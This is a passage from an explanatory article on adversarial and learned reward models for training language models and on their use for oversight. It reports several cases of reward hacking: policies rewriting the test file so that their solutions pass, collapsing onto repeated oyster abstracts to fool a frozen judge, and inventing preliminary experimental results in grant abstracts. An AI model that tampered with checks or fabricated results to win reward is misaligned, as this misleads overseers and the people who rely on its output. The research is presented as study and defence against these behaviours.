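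Supervised fine-tuning did best on this task, with a score of 0.945. A model can apparently learn to give the answer directly here, so making it discover its own reasoning doesn't help. In multiplication, by contrast, the fine-tuned model had to produce the product without written working, and it almost never succeeded.

### What the judge learns about correctness

Policy successes count as negatives in RAL, but this does little harm when each problem has one correct answer. Suppose the policy is right with probability s. Correct answers make up all the references and a share s of the negatives, so the ideal judge gives them a score of

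D = 1 / (1 + s),

and gives wrong answers 0. A correct answer's score falls from 0.67 at s = 0.5 to 0.5 at s = 1, but it always stays above a wrong answer's. The ideal judge's accuracy is 1 − s/2, which is only 52.5% when the policy is right 95% of the time. In the multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy did approach 50%, while its scores remained correlated with how close the answers were to the true product.

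The judge doesn't write out any working, so it probably can't multiply four-digit numbers exactly. It may use partial checks instead. The product of 4,327 and 2,518 must end in 6 and be close to 11 million, and these two facts rule out most wrong answers. Bou and colleagues don't test what the judge relies on, but they find that higher scores correlate with smaller errors, more strongly for larger judges.

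Policies also performed better when trained with larger judges. On Countdown-Code, policies with small judges stopped improving or got worse, while the one with a 14B judge approached the performance of a policy trained on verifiable reward, and the one with a 32B judge slightly exceeded it after 4,000 steps. The 32B judge was almost 19 times as large as the 1.7B policy, which makes training expensive, although the policy doesn't need the judge once training ends.

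Some of the judge's prompts gave it information about correctness beyond the reference answers. The multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the rules for a valid solution. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code references, and a program removed any that failed an exact check. The SMILES-to-formula prompt only stated the question, so that task gives the clearest evidence that a judge can infer correctness from examples.

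Countdown-Code also let the policy cheat by editing the file that tests its solution. Few models did so under RAL. The judge could easily detect this cheating, because its input showed whether the policy had changed the file, and no reference solution had changed it.

### Abstracts and a frozen judge

Bou and colleagues trained an 8B policy to write research abstracts, a task with no single correct answer. They always gave it the same instruction, which asked for a plausible abstract but named no field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical, so the policy could learn the intended subject only from its reward.

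When a 14B judge trained alongside the policy, almost all generated abstracts became biomedical. Their variety, measured by how much their embeddings differed, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

For comparison, another policy was trained against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was shown a real abstract and a generated one, told that the real abstracts were biomedical, and asked to pick the real one. The policy received a reward of 1 whenever Haiku picked the generated abstract. Its reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Both published examples describe 28 days of exposure and an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres.

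A judge that keeps training would soon learn that oysters are a sign of generated text. Haiku was frozen and compared only one generated abstract at a time with a real one, so it couldn't detect the repetition. The experiment is an example of reward exploitation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge, because the two judges were different models and one gave a probability while the other gave a yes-or-no verdict on a pair. Freezing a copy of the 14B judge partway through training would have been a more direct test.

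### Grant proposals

The last experiment used titles and abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A 32B policy wrote an abstract for each title, and the judge was a 235B Qwen3 model. Evaluators then saw the title with the real abstract and a generated one, and had to identify the generated one. The *fooling rate* is how often they chose wrongly, so 50% means they couldn't tell the difference. The human evaluators all had a doctorate in a biomedical field or were studying for one.

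| Author of the abstracts | Human evaluators fooled | Five language models fooled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| RAL | 55% | 35% |

The language models' judgements are stronger evidence that training worked than the human results are. The five models, none of which had been the judge in training, almost always recognised the other systems' abstracts, but RAL's fooled them about a third of the time. In the human results, RAL's 55% has a margin of error of 9 points either way, so it is consistent with guessing, and the policy's abstracts had already fooled people 44% of the time before training.

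Real proposals describe preliminary results, and the trained policy learned to include them too, although it was given only a title. One generated abstract claimed that the applicants had already tested a treatment for kidney injury in mice and that it worked better than the leading drug candidate. The reward depends only on resemblance to real proposals, so a convincing invented result scores higher than an honest statement that there is none. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

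Training remained unsteady despite the replay buffer and the averaged judge. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the policy found new ways to fool it, then recovered, and the final fooling rate also fluctuated. The judge's accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high, so it still recognised the methods the policy had used earlier.

### Other choices of positives and negatives

Three methods from 2025 choose their positive and negative examples differently. In GAD, from Ye and colleagues, the positives are answers from a stronger teacher model, and the negatives are answers from the student learning to imitate it. Teacher answers are easy to collect, but the discriminator gives the student no incentive to surpass the teacher, because an answer better than anything the teacher would write also looks unlike the teacher's.

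AIRL-S, from Jin and colleagues, learns a reward for the steps of a solution from reasoning filtered for correctness. According to Bou and colleagues, it combines this reward with a separate one for a correct final answer. AIRL-S therefore can't replace a checker, though it can add detail to the checker's result.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar present R-AIRL, which starts from complete expert reasoning. The policy's reasoning counts as positive when it reaches the same final answer as the expert's, and as negative when it doesn't, because the discriminator could separate them by style if all expert reasoning were positive and all policy reasoning negative. The negatives also include expert reasoning with artificial errors, which has the expert's style but faulty content.

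This largely removes the false negatives, but it also brings back much of what a verifier provides, because on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, matching the expert's answer is practically the same as being correct. Fanconi and colleagues accurately describe the method as verifier-free because it uses only the demonstrations, but the method wouldn't transfer easily to poems or grant proposals, where two good answers rarely match.

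The discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. With the best option for each combination of model and task, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations. On GSM8K with a 7B Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the last token, 70.1% with supervised fine-tuning and 38.4% when the discriminator scored every token. Scoring more tokens gives the discriminator more chances to make mistakes, which make the policy's reward noisier.

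Detailed scores were more useful for finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single mistake into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens. With a Llama 3.1 discriminator that scored every token, this drop was within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted mistakes were swapped operators and altered numbers, which are probably easier to locate than a plausible step that doesn't follow from the one before.

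## Whether fresh negatives stop the policy from exploiting its reward

The frozen judge kept rewarding abstracts about oysters because nothing lowered their score as they became more common. When the negatives come from the policy's samples, an exploit that becomes common in those samples also becomes common among the negatives, so its score falls.

How far the score falls depends on how often the exploit occurs in the reference answers. Suppose 10% of the reference answers have a feature, such as an ominous tone in a story, and a share q of the policy's answers have it. The ideal discriminator gives an answer with the feature a score of 0.1/(0.1 + q), and an answer without it a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 1 − q).

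| Policy's answers with the feature | D with the feature | D without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The reward discourages a feature when the policy uses it more often than the references do and encourages it when the policy uses it less often, so fresh negatives correct overuse. They remove all reward for an exploit only if no reference contains it. Its ideal score is then zero, however rarely the policy uses it.

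### A discriminator combined with a verifier

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a discriminator on a task with a known exploit. Its method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), multiplies the discriminator's score, D, by the result of an automatic checker, so an answer that passes earns D and one that fails earns 0. The discriminator's negatives are the policy's passing answers only. Because failing answers already earn 0, the discriminator only has to learn how the passing ones differ from the demonstrations. It trains for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn from it.

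The task was a version of Countdown-Code. The checker ran the submitted solution against the submitted test file, so a policy could pass by rewriting the test. A separate check with the original test measured true accuracy, and the gap between the two scores was the rate of successful tampering. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained cheating. Every method started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on these demonstrations.

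Training on the checker alone led to tampering in more than 96% of answers at all three strengths of a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, including zero. With VARL, the tampering rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy trained on the original test.

Tampering under VARL rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the policy. This rise and fall is the experiment's best evidence that fresh negatives remove an exploit. The drop from 96% to 1% is weaker evidence because it measures the effect of adding a discriminator at all. A frozen discriminator might also have rejected tampering, but none of the comparisons includes one. The run also lasted only about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 problems in batches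 of 128), which left little time for the exploit to return.

The 1% is also lower than the ideal discriminator would predict. With 10% cheating in the demonstrations, the reward should favour tampering whenever the policy does it less than 10% of the time. Old samples may explain the difference, because half of the discriminator's negatives are drawn at random from all the passing answers so far. Tampered answers from around step 30 can therefore remain among the negatives after the policy has stopped producing them.

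Tampering was also rare under RAL. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* points to the cheating examples in VARL's initial training as the difference between the two methods, since RAL's policies had less opportunity to learn the exploit.

Multiplying the two scores rather than adding them matters when cheating is easy. Suppose tampering always passes and gets D = 0, while an honest attempt passes 20% of the time and gets D = 0.5. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, tampering gets 1 and an honest attempt gets 0.7 on average. Tampering gets the higher reward until honest attempts pass half the time. If the reward is the product, tampering gets 0 and an honest attempt gets 0.1 on average. In the experiments, the choice made a large difference on Countdown-Code but little on a bug-fixing task.

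### Why the reward is D itself

With the product, the average reward equals the share of answers that pass times the average discriminator reward among passing answers. If that discriminator average is negative, passing more often lowers the average reward. The next table shows the reward for a passing answer under four formulas, all of which give a failing answer 0.

| Reward for a passing answer | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.999 |
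|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | −1.39 | 0 | 6.9 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 31.6 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Under the log-ratio, a correct answer with D = 0.2 gets a lower reward than a wrong one. The next two formulas are never negative, but with them a single answer with D close to 1 can dominate an update. D itself stays between 0 and 1, which limits the variance of the policy's updates and prevents any answer from gaining much by looking extremely human.

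This choice also corresponds to a divergence. If p and q are the frequencies of an answer among the demonstrations and among the policy's passing answers, the ideal discriminator's average score over the latter is

1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ = Σ (p − q)²/(p + q).

Δ is the *Vincze–Le Cam divergence*, which is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap. The average score is therefore 1/2 at best and 0 at worst.

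Damani and colleagues also used VARL to address problems of style. In bug fixing, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on unit tests rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. In story writing, the reward came from a fixed language model that compared each story with a human one, instead of from a checker. Training on this model's judgments alone made more than half the stories ominous, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL brought the mix of tones much closer to that of human stories. A different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. This was only slightly less often than it preferred stories from the model trained without a discriminator.

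### When the correction works

A discriminator can reject an exploit only if the exploit is visible in its input. In Countdown-Code, the discriminator received both files, so it could easily detect a changed test. In that task and in bug fixing, it never received the policy's reasoning, so a fault confined to the reasoning did not lower the policy's reward. For stories, it received another language model's short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. An exploit that left this description unchanged would not lower the reward either.

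Giving the discriminator more input doesn't always help. When it received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between long and short, and their quality scores were lower. The discriminator also needs enough capacity to use the input, and RAL's smaller judges apparently lacked that capacity on Countdown-Code.

The correction can also come too late. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of the policy's samples, only about 40% of batches of 512 negatives contain an example of it, so the policy can start to benefit from the exploit before the discriminator has enough examples to learn to reject it.

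Rules that slow the discriminator to keep training stable can lengthen this delay. VARL skips the discriminator's update unless its accuracy on the latest batch of policy answers is below 80%. Suppose the discriminator correctly rejects 90% of ordinary policy answers but accepts every instance of a new exploit. Its accuracy drops below 80% only once the exploit makes up more than 11% of the answers. The delay wastes some computation if the policy is writing text that nobody uses, but a robot that discovers a high-scoring way to throw the mug may break it long before the next update.

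Finally, the discriminator has to keep rejecting an exploit after the policy has abandoned it. RAL's buffer held only recent batches, so older exploits eventually dropped out. VARL combines a buffer of recent answers with one that keeps an approximately uniform sample from the whole run. If an exploit appeared in every passing answer for 10 steps out of 1,000, it would make up about 1% of the second buffer. If half of a batch of 512 negatives came from that buffer, the batch would contain two or three examples of the exploit. That is a weak training signal, but a buffer of recent answers alone would eventually contain no examples.

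Even when a discriminator meets all these conditions, training has corrected only the errors in the reward that one policy reached. A new policy trained on the saved reward may find others.

### Resemblance as a target

Fresh negatives keep the policy from drifting away from the references, but the references may be a poor target. If 10% of them contain cheating, the ideal reward favours cheating until the policy cheats 10% of the time. More training brings the policy closer to that rate, and only better references or a separate check can lower it.

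The reward also penalises improvements. Suppose 1% of the references use a better method and the policy learns to use it 20% of the time. The ideal score is 0.05 for answers with the better method and 0.55 for the rest, so the policy learns to go back to the ordinary method. A checker restores the incentive to improve, but only on the qualities it measures. In VARL, a fix that passes more tests can earn a higher reward. A complete rewrite that passes the same tests and is easier to maintain may earn less than a small patch, because most programmers in the dataset made small patches.

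Fresh negatives also can't help with facts that the discriminator has no way to check. Two abstracts with identical text get the same score, even if one reports a real experiment and the other an invented one.

For example, RAL's policy invented preliminary results for its grant abstracts. Besides the kidney treatment, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* includes an abstract claiming that the applicants had identified a protein, Zfp335, as critical to young blood stem cells, and had preliminary data showing that it works poorly in old ones. The abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. The adversarial correction makes this problem worse, because an honest abstract without preliminary results is easy to recognise as generated.

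### Reward models trained on preferences

Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons instead of references. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The reward model R then learns to predict the choice, usually with

P(y is better than y') = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y') − R(y))).

The negative example is the answer the person liked less, whoever wrote it. If the policy writes an answer better than any existing one, that answer can win the comparison and count as a positive. Zeng and colleagues say this kind of training aims to teach a model to distinguish better behaviour from worse, which should help it generalise beyond imitation.

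The coverage problem remains, because the comparisons usually involve answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When a policy optimised a small model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

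A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model simulated the human feedback. Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and most versions of the method had eight training runs.

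Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample of all of them. This resembles the benefit of replay in adversarial training. Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round was the most reliable, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so correcting a reward doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from the reward's earlier errors.

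The experiment supports refreshing the comparisons, but its models are tiny by current standards. Real annotators may also find it harder to notice what has gone wrong because, unlike the simulated human, they can get tired or be misled.

### Searching for the errors in advance

A designer can also look for a reward model's errors before the real policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to attack the reward model. If R₁ is the model under attack and R₂ a second reward model, the attacking policy earns

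R₁ − λR₂,

where λ is usually greater than 1, as long as R₁ rates the answer above an ordinary one. It therefore looks for answers that the first model likes and the second dislikes. The method adds about 1,000 of these as the losing side of new comparisons, with ordinary answers of above-average score as the winners, and retrains the reward model from scratch.

In a simulated test with 128 prompts, the attack found a bad answer with a high score for at least 99% of them. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded for at most 19%. An ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced such answers for only about 8%, so a deliberate search can find errors that normal training hasn't reached. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the bad answers that scored highly had no punctuation,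 and others had random text in the middle.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning could then run for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before the policy began to exploit the reward. This is strong evidence that targeted negatives help, but the method finds only errors on which the two models' scores differ. It misses confident but false answers that both models overrate, because the attack is not rewarded for producing them. It may also use a good answer as a negative if the second model scores that answer too low.

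Bukharin and colleagues tested when disagreement is a useful label. Its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but −0.70 for the attacking policy's answers. Disagreement can therefore help select bad answers after an attack, but it would be a poor penalty to apply throughout training.

Other systems update the reward model during the policy's training, and they differ in where the new labels come from. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together and reports that this counters exploitation of a fixed reward model, but its updates depend on an external language model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses groups of the policy's own answers and the reward model's estimate of their average quality. This keeps the training data current without new human labels, but it is unclear what would correct an exploit that the reward model already scores above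 average.

Fresh labels don't guarantee stable training either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates reward-model and policy updates, with a simulator choosing between answers. It found that the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. A small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

A reward model may also become safer without fresh negatives. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a reward model on existing data to make it pessimistic. They report that, on a standard summarisation dataset, a policy could then maximise the reward without exploiting it, even with no penalty for moving away from the data.

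### Using such rewards for oversight

Oversight means checking that an AI system does what people intended, including on tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. Sun and van der Schaar point out that helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to quantify directly, but that examples of good behaviour can express them. Bou and colleagues similarly argue that in scientific work, an expert may recognise a good experimental protocol at a glance without being able to specify a reward for it, and that fixed judges with written criteria can be brittle. They expect learned judges to become more useful as language models improve.

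Damani and colleagues argue that an adversarial reward can discourage exploitation when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour, but they say VARL won't always prevent it. They also reduced training instability but didn't eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about refreshed preferences, and call for methods that can withstand more capable models.

The main argument against relying on an adversarial reward for oversight is that the policy gets more reward when it fools the judge. This is harmless if the only way to fool the judge is to do the task well, as in multiplication, but dangerous if the judge reads a system's account of its work and can't inspect the work itself. Zeng and colleagues describe alignment as including the absence of deception and manipulation, and rewarding a system for reports that look honest doesn't ensure that absence.

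Human comparisons address part of this objection, because a person can prefer an honest answer to a more typical one, but only if they can tell which answer is honest. In the grant experiment, evaluators with biomedical training picked out the generated abstract only 45% of the time. Unless they had also received the data, their preferences would have discouraged invented results no better than the judge's scores did.
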